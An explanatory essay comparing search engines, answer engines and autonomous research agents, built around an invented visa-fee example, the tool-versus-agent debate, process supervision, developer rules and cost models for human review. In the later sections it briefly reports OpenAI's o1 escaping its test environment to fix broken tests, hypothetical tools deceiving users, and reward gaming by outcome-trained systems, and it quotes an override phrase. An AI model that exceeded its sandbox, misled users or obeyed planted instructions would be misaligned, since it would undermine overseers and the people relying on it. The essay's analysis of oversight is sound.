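# Human-in-the-loop versus autonomous AI: what full autonomy would require of search and reasoning tools

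## What a search engine leaves to its user and what an agent takes over

"Human-in-the-loop" and "autonomous" describe different ways of dividing work between a person and an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person must judge or approve a result before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the result takes effect before anyone has a chance to stop it. Writers on autonomous weapons use the same phrases for weapons that a person must fire, that a person can call off, and that operate without a person.

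A search engine returns a ranked list of pages and leaves the user to judge them. An answer engine writes one answer from pages it has retrieved, usually with links to them. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal without being told each one. A deep research agent searches, reads many pages and writes a cited report. The search engine does the least of these, so the user's work is easiest to see there.

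### How a search engine works

There is no central register of web pages, so a search engine has to find them. Google describes three stages in its guide to its search engine. First, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download them. Other software then analyses the text, images and video, groups near-identical pages, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the information in the index, a very large database. When somebody types a search, the engine looks through the index for matching pages and returns them in order. Many pages never appear in the results. Site owners can block crawlers, some pages require a login, and Google does not promise to index every page it processes.

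The order of search results depends on hundreds of factors. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* groups the main ones under the meaning of the query (a search for "change laptop brightness" also finds pages that use the word "adjust"), the relevance of the page, its quality, its usability, and the searcher's own context, such as location. The weights shift with the query, so freshness counts for more in a search for news than in a search for a definition. Software has to estimate quality indirectly, and one sign Google uses is whether other prominent websites link to the page. Such links are reasonable evidence about the page as a whole, but none of the signals Google lists tests a particular sentence on it, so a well-linked page can still contain a wrong number.

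Under each title in the list is a snippet, a line or two of preview. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, software picks the snippet from the page's content to fit the query, so the same page can show different snippets in different searches. Sometimes it uses a description that the site's owner wrote instead. The engine gives the user only an estimate of which pages are worth reading and a preview of each.

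The rest falls to the user, and it comes to seven jobs:

1. Say what is wanted.
2. Choose what to open.
3. Judge whether a source deserves trust.
4. Compare sources with one another.
5. Decide when there is enough evidence.
6. Draw the conclusion.
7. Answer for it.

People do most of these jobs without noticing, and often badly. Someone in a hurry will copy a number from the top snippet and skip everything between the query and the conclusion. Answering for the conclusion differs from the other jobs because it takes no skill or effort at the time. Whoever answers for it has to explain, put things right or pay if it turns out to be wrong.

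### An invented example: the visa fee

Suppose a traveller wants to know what a visa for some country costs, and the fee rose from €60 to €85 in March of this year. The consulate's page gives €85 in a table near the bottom. A popular two-year-old travel guide, which many other sites link to, still gives €60. In a forum post from May, a man complains that the clerk asked for €85 and he had brought only €60.

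When she types her query into a search engine, the guide comes first, with "€60" in its snippet. The consulate comes second, with a snippet about opening hours, and the forum post comes third, with "€85" in its snippet. The search engine doesn't compare the two figures. If she reads down the list, she sees that they conflict and opens the consulate's page, where she finds the answer. If she stops at the first snippet, nobody notices that its figure is outdated until she reaches the counter. The search engine doesn't guarantee that she finds the right figure, but it shows the evidence of the mistake to the one person who can act on it.

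### What an answer engine takes over

An answer engine starts from the same index. According to Google's guide to its generative AI features, the ordinary ranking systems first fetch relevant pages, and a model then writes a response from them with links to supporting pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model also generates a batch of related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. AI Mode, a tab in Google Search, works like this. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as answering with generated prose rather than a ranked list.

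The user still says what she wants, sometimes at greater length. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that queries in AI Mode run about three times longer than traditional ones. But the system now does the choosing, comparing and concluding. In Selker and Wu's (2024) *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, a few prospective car buyers researched a purchase with Google, with ChatGPT, and with both. One of them expected ChatGPT to be quicker than Google, "where I would need to research myself". The study recorded only five people's answers and used a model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about quality, but it does illustrate what people think they are handing over.

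For the visa, the answer engine might wrongly write that the fee is €60 and link to the guide. The model could have caught the error, but only if the passages it retrieved contained both figures and it compared them while writing. The traveller sees only the €60 figure. If she follows the link, she finds that the guide does give €60, so the citation supports the claim even though the claim is wrong. Checking the link tells her only about citation support, meaning whether the cited page contains the claim. To verify the fee she would need independent evidence, such as the consulate's page, and finding that means taking back the jobs she had handed over.

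Search engines and agents have begun to merge in their interfaces, so a product's name is a poor guide to which tasks its user still does. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the company is building "one seamless experience" across its AI answers and traditional search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has also put agents inside AI Mode, at first for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. Users can still choose a plain list of results. Since May 2024 Google has offered a filter that shows only web results, and Microsoft's Bing is testing a similar tab, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026).

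### What a deep research agent takes over

A deep research agent runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. Software around the model gives it tools and runs it in a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that loop to three actions: search, fetch and stop. At each step the model picks one action based on the question, its past actions and what they returned. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, much like the list a human searcher would see. A fetch returns the content of one page. The loop repeats until the model picks stop and writes its answer.

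Yu and colleagues separate deep search, which hunts for specific facts, from deep research, which turns many sources into a report. Both use the same three actions. They write the research report as

r = f<sub>θ</sub>(q, D)

where q is the question, D is the pool of pages the agent has gathered, and f<sub>θ</sub> is the model with its learned parameters θ. A page that never enters D cannot correct the report. And because θ holds whatever the model picked up in training, a sentence in the report may come from there and from no page at all.

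Most of the seven jobs have a place in this loop. Fetch is the choice of what to open, and stop is the decision that there is enough evidence. Here is how the work falls in each system:

| Job | Search engine | Answer engine | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is wanted | User | User; the system adds queries | User; the agent breaks the request into parts |
| Choose what to open | User | System | Agent |
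| Judge whether a source deserves trust | User, with the ranking as a hint | Mostly the ranking | Agent, with the ranking as a hint |
| Compare sources | User | System, among the pages it retrieved | Agent, among the pages it fetched |
| Decide when there is enough evidence | User | System, unless the user asks again | Agent |
| Draw the conclusion | User | System | Agent |
| Answer for it | A person or company | A person or company | A person or company |

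Yu and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to classify the mistakes in records of agents' runs. On 403 tasks from four sets of hard web questions, the judge flagged GPT-5-mini for stopping too early in 174 and MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, in only 18. But it flagged MiroThinker-30B for overlooking evidence it had already retrieved in 50 tasks, against 6 for GPT-5-mini. In a separate test of 100 research reports from each of two systems, the judge flagged neglected contradictions or over-reliance on one source in 10 reports from one and 23 from the other. These figures are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes agents make than for estimating how often they make them, because both search models are small next to the strongest of 2026 and an early stop does not always mean a wrong answer. On one question set, the judge passed only 19 of GPT-5-mini's 100 runs,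 yet 41 gave the right answer.

An agent might get the visa question as one line in a request to plan and cost a two-week trip. It searches, gets the same three results, fetches the guide and finds €60. It then tries the consulate's page, but the site blocks automated visitors. Across the four question sets, MiroThinker-30B met such blocks in 1,127 of its 19,574 steps, nearly 6%. A person with a browser would usually get through. The agent can still correct its answer by fetching the forum post, finding €85 there and searching for a recent change. Or it can stop and put €60 in a table of costs, citing the guide.

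Before the report appears, only the agent can notice the outdated figure, either when it compares its sources or when it decides whether to stop. The traveller never sees the three results side by side. The search engine had shown her both €60 and €85, more or less by accident, but now the disagreement appears only in a log of the agent's steps, if it is recorded at all.

Suppose she then lets the agent file the visa application as well. If the form waits for her to press "pay", she is in the loop. If the agent files in an hour unless she cancels, she is on the loop, and if it files overnight and sends her a receipt, she is out of the loop. Only the first requires her to look at the figure. Even then, she may press the button without checking it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. She can also be in the loop for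 the payment but out of it for the research that produced the figure.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long used finer scales of autonomy than in, on and out of the loop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which makes autonomy a design choice as much as a measure of ability. The paper runs one request for a research report through all five levels, with the same model and tools each time.

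At level 1 the user is an **operator**. She plans and directs the work, visits the consulate's page herself, and calls on the agent for help such as suggesting queries or summarising a page she has open. At level 2 she is a **collaborator**, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can edit what it has done or take over at any point. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's example, an agent that cannot get past a paywall tells the user, who decides whether the article matters. Likewise, the agent would tell the traveller that the consulate's page had failed to load, and she could open it in her own browser.

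At level 3 she is a **consultant**. The agent leads, but it asks for her preferences and checks its references with her. She may have no way to take over, but she can pause it and request changes, and she might well object to a two-year-old guide. At level 4 she is an **approver**, and the agent contacts her only when it cannot get past an obstacle or needs a password or her consent to a consequential action. The level 4 agent in the example asks for credentials when it meets a login screen and otherwise ignores articles it cannot reach. It would leave the official page out of the evidence without telling her, and might then ask her to approve a payment of €60. At level 5 she is an **observer**, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

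Role names can mislead because some scales assign them to the AI and others to the user. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person invokes it, which is nearly the reverse of the user as consultant in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The two papers also seem to differ on whether any agent has reached full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* repeats an earlier claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists two examples at level 5, its top level: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which writes research papers. Much of the difference is probably one of definition, since an agent can run without human involvement and still leave people to decide whether to use its output.

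A search engine is at most a level 1 tool on this scale, since it does nothing until its user types. An answer engine also acts only when asked, but it fits level 1 awkwardly because it makes many judgements about which sources to use in answering a single question. Deep research agents range from level 3 to level 5, depending on their design. An agent that invites changes to its plan and checks its references with the user is at level 3. One that shows the plan and interrupts only for passwords or approvals is at level 4. One that goes from request to finished report with no way for the user to intervene is at level 5 for the research, however carefully the user reads the report afterwards.

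## The argument over AI that advises and AI that acts

Researchers were arguing over whether AI should give advice or act on it long before deep research agents existed. In 2012 GiveWell, which evaluates charities, decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained the decision in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). One reason was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool.

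### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the suggestion. In his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would score highest on some measure P, given data D. A tool then reports A to its user, along with A's likely results and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out A.

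Programmers can usually separate a calculation from the action that follows it, so Karnofsky thought they could choose to build a tool even if the machine outperformed people at everything. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anyone.

His tool explains more than many search products do now. If asked about the visa fee, it would show both €60 and €85, with the source page for each. An answer engine that writes "€60" and adds a link gives the traveller only one of the options.

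A research system also has to collect D, and some critics told Karnofsky that collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed, or use a few safe actions chosen beforehand, such as Google queries, and recommend any further collection to a person. People could let it skip particular reviews "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended". A deep research agent that only reads and writes fits this description fairly well, except for that last condition. It chooses which pages to read, and by Karnofsky's standard someone should first have shown that it chooses them well.

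Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, replied that the tool might be the best design but was much less simple than it sounded. "Show the user a plan" sounds harmless, but a programmer has to specify how the system picks its explanation. If it picks whatever makes the user's beliefs most accurate, it may favour predictions that come true because she heard them. If it picks whatever leads to the best result, it may tell her a falsehood that gets her to do the right thing.

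Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible positions. He admitted that he had not managed to state precisely what a person adds by approving a machine's suggestion. For search tools, that question seems more pressing than the paradoxes about explanations. The traveller can check a visa fee on one official page, but to check a report's claim that most studies find no effect, she would have to look at the studies the agent read and those it skipped.

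### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky had argued that most software advises its user. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without asking permission, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture, because human advice would be more trouble than it was worth. The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will displace tools because they are cheaper to run and perform better.

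One argument for removing the human check uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the most a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a human check takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. As the machine improves, its owner has more reason to drop the check.

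Gwern also uses the history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing through human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A reviewer helps only while she fixes more errors than she introduces, and as the program improves, she has less to fix but still makes mistakes of her own. Chess is an unusually clear case because every game has a result. Research reports have no such result, so their readers can't easily tell when their corrections have started to do harm.

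The performance argument is that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at. A medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Similarly, an agent that reads one page before choosing its next query can find things that a single round of retrieval misses. Gwern offers a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when action doesn't help, and real agents may not have. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini tended to stop its searches too early, a small example of an agent using its freedom badly.

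Gwern considers Google Maps a poor example of a harmless tool, because so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic without controlling any cars. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can find may be to use the AI itself. If a traveller asks how to keep up with changes in visa fees, an honest tool might suggest that she let it check the consulate's page every morning and update her form.

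Karnofsky had already answered an early version of the competition argument, writing that if people rush to release unsafe agents to get ahead, the remedy is security measures that stop them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The evidence on cost and convenience favours Gwern, since companies that once sold only search and chat now sell agents.

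The performance claim is harder to judge. The model in a deep research agent learns much of what it knows by predicting fixed text, without taking actions. Without its search tools, the model is still a capable adviser, much as Karnofsky expected. But this training can also teach a model to imitate agents, as Gwern noticed in GPT-3, an early language model.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

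Someone who can't confirm an answer may still be able to judge whether the system used a sensible method to find it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun developed this idea at Ought, a lab that built its research assistant, Elicit, on the same principle. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), they contrast supervising outcomes, which means adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, with supervising process, which means judging whether each step is sound. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for instance, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

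Their example of a process is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question and searches for studies. She checks whether each study fits the question, is a randomised trial or a combined analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She drops any study that fails and summarises the rest. If nothing is left, she relaxes the question and searches again. Each step is small enough for a person to demonstrate or grade.

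Stuhlmüller and Byun had two reasons to prefer judging a system by its process rather than its outcomes. For some questions, such as a policy's effects over thirty years, the outcome comes too late to learn from. And a system that learns only from final scores may find ways to raise them without doing the job better. If travellers rate their trip plans on the day they receive them, a neat table with the wrong fee scores as well as one with the right fee, so training on those ratings rewards neat tables. A process check would instead test whether the agent had consulted an official source for the fee.

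The idea has some experimental support from mathematics. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a model that learned to score solutions from feedback on individual steps was much more reliable than one that learned from final answers. OpenAI did not know how far the result would carry beyond mathematics. There is reason for caution, since a line of algebra is usually right or wrong by itself, while the choice to trust a website is a matter of degree. Karnofsky later took up the idea too, according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. It is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because training rewards a step if an overseer approves of it in advance, whatever it later leads to.

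The weak point of human review is the amount of reading. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MiroThinker-30B averaged about 49 steps per question. Suppose a person needs one minute to review each step and the agent needs five minutes for the whole run. Review then takes 49 of the 54 minutes. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten the job by only 9%, so nearly all further savings have to come from reading less.

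Some steps are also hidden. Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem in a written chain of thought. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that OpenAI hides this text from users and developers and shows them at most a summary, because the text may contain material that breaks the company's own rules and because competitors could benefit from it.

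A reader who goes through even a complete record line by line may still miss a mistake. When the agent settles on €60 in the visa example, every line of its record looks reasonable. The agent never looked for a second source, but that omission is hard to notice in a list of the steps it took. A reader who checked the record against a written procedure requiring an official source for every fee would see what was missing.

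In Stuhlmüller and Byun's design, people demonstrate and grade the small tasks while building the system. Trained components then carry out those tasks, and another component looks for errors. This solves the problem of speed, but no person looks at the particular case. The quality of the result depends on how well the components handle cases unlike their training examples, and on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the components it checks.

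Some products show the user a plan. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model released in March 2026, can present its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. This helps if the agent has misunderstood the request, but the traveller cannot learn from a plan that the consulate's page will fail to load.

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that builders can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system at once, which makes its components lose their separate meanings. This had already happened with image and language software. They hoped that people would choose readable systems for the most important uses, provided that researchers had made those systems good enough by then.

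### The case for stopping short

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They are most concerned about risks to human life. Unlike much of the 2012 debate, their argument doesn't depend on machines being superintelligent, since an ordinary mistake does more damage when nobody can stop it.

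One objection is that human control also brings risks. Gwern points to aviation, where human error now causes most accidents and the benefit of having a pilot monitor the autopilot is uncertain. But airlines have decades of records for making that comparison, while very few exist for web agents. The danger also depends on what an agent can access. An unsupervised agent that only reads public pages can mislead the traveller, while a supervised one with her bank card can spend her money if she approves payments by habit.

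Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, return to the idea of an AI that only advises. They think current training methods push AI towards agency, so researchers would have to build a non-agentic system on purpose, whereas Karnofsky had thought software would be a tool by default. In their proposed system, Scientist AI, one part would generate theories that explain the available data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of their uncertainty. Asked about the visa, such a system might give a high probability to €85, on the theory that the fee rose after the guide came out, but it would not file the form.

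They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents that other people build. This would help only if its probabilities were accurate, and if the guardrail blocked actions automatically, nobody would review those decisions. Gwern's performance argument also applies, because a system that is not allowed to choose what to look up next could perform worse than one that is.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice, which offers a way round part of this dispute. Competition may favour the higher of their five levels, but if the same model can work at any of them, a company or a regulator can still insist on a lower one.

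That works only if the agent stays at the level its designers chose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, casts doubt on this by arguing that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This one case shows that a model can exceed its limits, but not how often that happens.

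### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents, and their published rules for these agents fall between Karnofsky's tool and full autonomy. OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. The company compares an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted. The agent should prefer reversible actions, keep irreversible ones to a minimum and disclose them.

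Under the more detailed October 2025 edition, a model should ask when the right action depends on a guess about what the user wants. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. The model should also express uncertainty, take extra care before sending an email or deleting anything, and do nothing if two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. An August 2026 update added guidance on false premises and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

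By default, text that a search agent reads on a web page has no authority over it, so the words "ignore all previous instructions" should have no effect. Since October 2025, however, a model has been allowed to treat a tool's output as having implied authority in some cases, if that fits the user's intention and avoids unwanted side effects. An agent filling in a visa form needs this flexibility to follow the form's instructions, but it must also recognise traps that look like instructions.

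Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts that strict rules are more predictable and easier to check, and favours them where mistakes would be severe. Elsewhere it prefers judgement, because rules cannot cover every situation. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, such as an authorised person's instruction to stop, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. Karnofsky is among the document's contributors.

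Under both sets of rules, the model works alone until it judges that it needs a person, so it has to recognize when to ask. That might work well for the visa payment, which is clearly consequential. It works less well for the fee, because an agent that has seen only the guide has a citation and sees no conflict, so it has no reason to express doubt.

These documents set targets, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet its own. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely the company's models follow the Model Spec in 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by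 how often such cases arise. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses, which is another reason for caution. Most importantly for autonomy, the public test covers only simple text conversations, while OpenAI tests agents internally.

### Where the arguments run out

Several of these disagreements depend on quantities that have to be measured. Karnofsky would let a system skip a review once people knew that the step worked, which requires knowing the step's error rate without review. Gwern's chess example raises the question of when a reviewer starts to introduce more errors than she corrects, and the answer may differ between a visa fee and a medical review. Process supervision needs evidence that sound-looking steps lead to correct reports. The developers' rules need evidence that a model expresses uncertainty on the questions it gets wrong, and that it stays within its scope when a shortcut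 is available.

An agent's value depends as much on what it replaces as on its error rate. An agent that gets one fee in twenty wrong would be a poor replacement for a traveller who always reads the consulate's page, but perhaps a good one for someone who copies the first snippet she sees.

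## Calculating what a missing check costs

Whether an agent can work without a reviewer depends on how often it makes mistakes, how many of them the reviewer would catch, and what the rest would cost. Few people know these quantities for the systems they use. Five short calculations with invented numbers still show which quantities matter most and which assumptions can make the results wrong.

### Errors over many steps

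Suppose a task takes N steps, every step has to be right, and each is right with probability p whatever happened at the others. The chance P that all of them succeed is

P = p<sup>N</sup>

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, 20 steps all succeed only 36% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this formula and an upper limit. If ε is the error rate per step, the probability P that all N steps succeed is never more than e<sup>−εN</sup>, where e is about 2.718. The product εN is the expected number of errors, so a task with one expected error succeeds at most 37% of the time, whether it has 20 steps with a 5% error rate or a million steps with a one-in-a-million error rate.

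Adding a checker that catches and repairs 80% of the errors as they occur would cut the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, and all 20 steps would succeed 82% of the time.

| Steps | Chance of success without a checker | Chance of success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 49 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

MiroThinker-30B averaged about 49 steps per question in tests by Yu and colleagues, so the number of steps in the third row is realistic for a search agent.

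The formula is too pessimistic if agents recover from errors unaided. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in records of agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them on their own, typically within two or three steps. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. An agent that corrects a third of its errors has an effective error rate of about 3.4% per step instead of 5%, which raises its chance of success over 20 steps from 36% to 50%. Newer models may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But partial recovery seems to help little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none.

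The formula is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of that difference. They then model the effect of recovery, treating each run as clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

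A mistake also has to be repaired once a checker detects it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that caused the mistake. No person checked the annotations. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often a warning prevents one. Still, the 80% in the calculation has to cover both detection and repair.

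Error accumulation is also hard to tell apart from other causes of failure. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent with tools got 25% of its questions about program code right, while another approach using the same model got 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and *Less Is More* calculates that 90% accuracy per step would leave it with about 59% success. Multiplying the other approach's score by 59% gives about 34%, so accumulation at that rate could explain much of the gap, but the paper did not isolate the cause.

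### When a human review pays

A human review is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed its cost:

e × d × L > k

A review is worth its cost when e × d × L is greater than k, where e is the chance that a result is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and k is the cost of the review. With an error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 60%, a loss of €1,000 and a review cost of €20, each review prevents €30 of losses on average, so it is worth doing. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, each review prevents €15 of losses on average and costs more than it saves, even though the agent's error rate is the same. The reviewer has to catch at least 40% of errors to break even.

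Detection and correction each reduce d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the US food-assistance programme. In its central case, AI has an 80% chance of flagging a detectable error and a person then has an 80% chance of correcting it, so only 64% of detectable errors get fixed. A failed correction still takes up the reviewer's time.

The detection rate can also fall as the agent improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. If the agent's error rate drops to 2%, a reviewer who still catches 60% of errors prevents only €12 of losses per result, and in practice she may catch fewer. Her employer then saves money by dropping the review. This can be sensible, because the expected loss without review is now €20 per result, down from €50. But the formula calculates the loss for each result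 separately, and a better system usually gets more work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while its error rate halves, so it makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

Reviewers introduce errors too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states the rule in a form that can include them. A review pays if

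q < 1 − r − k/L

where q is the chance that the result was right to begin with and r is the chance that it is wrong after the review. Suppose the €20 reviewer who catches 60% of errors also spoils 1% of the correct results. That costs €9.50 per review and leaves a benefit of €20.50, which barely covers her time. If she spoils 2%, the review no longer pays. Gwern's chess players had reached that point by about 2007.

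The loss L is an average, which can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. If one error in a hundred costs €50,000 instead of €1,000, the average loss rises to €1,490, and even the reviewer who catches only 30% of errors is worth the €20 she costs. A company that has seen only a few dozen errors probably doesn't know whether it faces such rare, expensive ones.

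A reviewer can also check only part of a result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts written by AI. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, which saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer was better than chance at guessing which line was wrong. So if 2% of drafts contain an error, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves 12 on average, while one lookup takes 3 minutes and saves nearly 4. The paper tested each level of effort on only 25 faulty drafts, and people may be better or worse at choosing what to look up. But someone without time to check a whole trip plan can still gain by checking the visa fee.

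The effort a check takes depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that reviewing everything can be worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than producing the result, but not when it takes nearly as much effort as deciding. The visa fee is easy to check, while a claim that most studies find no effect is hard to check.

### When to answer and when to ask

An agent could save its user most of this reviewing if it knew when to ask. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and asking a person costs h and always produces the right answer. An agent with a chance q of being right expects q − (1 − q)c if it answers and 1 − h if it asks. It should answer only if

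q > 1 − h/(1 + c)

If the penalty is 9 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for asking, the agent needs to be more than 98% sure to answer without asking. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, 90% is enough.

This is the same rule as for reviews, except that the difference between a right and a wrong answer, 1 + c, replaces the loss L, and r is zero because the person never errs. If the person is right only 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 98% to 93%, so the agent should ask less often.

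The calculation fails if the agent's confidence is wrong. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time will answer, and its answers will be worth 0 on average because the losses cancel the gains, whereas asking would have been worth 0.8. So the agent needs good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches its share of correct answers. Pan and colleagues add that it also needs discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that reports 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 98% it would ask about every question. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent finds its reasoning incomplete and hands the question to a person, whereas many accuracy scores would record a missing answer.

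The agent's confidence also has to be in the claim itself. An agent that is 99% sure the travel guide says €60 may still be unsure whether the guide is right. Even if each of 20 independent claims in a report is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 67%.

The downside of asking also grows with the number of questions. A traveller who has already answered a dozen will probably give the next one less thought, so their answers become a little less reliable with each question.

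### A second opinion from a similar model

Another model can do the checking more cheaply than a person. The error rate that remains afterwards is

e × (1 − d)

where d is again the share of errors that the checker catches and corrects. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and the checker misses a tenth of the errors, 1% remain. If the checker misses 60% of them, 6% remain. A checker can be right 90% of the time on questions in general and still miss 60% of this agent's errors, because both find the same questions hard.

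Several proposals for making agents reliable assume that this doesn't happen. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes a vote among runs of a model and, in its basic version, assumes that their errors are independent, on the grounds that each run has a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. It also assumes that wrong runs don't tend to give the same wrong answer. Under these assumptions, five runs that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority in 0.9% of cases. But if something misleads all the runs in the same way in 6% of cases, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 6%. A new random seed doesn't change which page the search engine puts first, so five runs that all read the travel guide could vote unanimously for €60.

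Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that their errors are independent. They also point out that a checker with no new information only reprocesses what the agent already had. For the visa, a weak model that opens the consulate's page would be a better checker than a strong one that rereads the guide.

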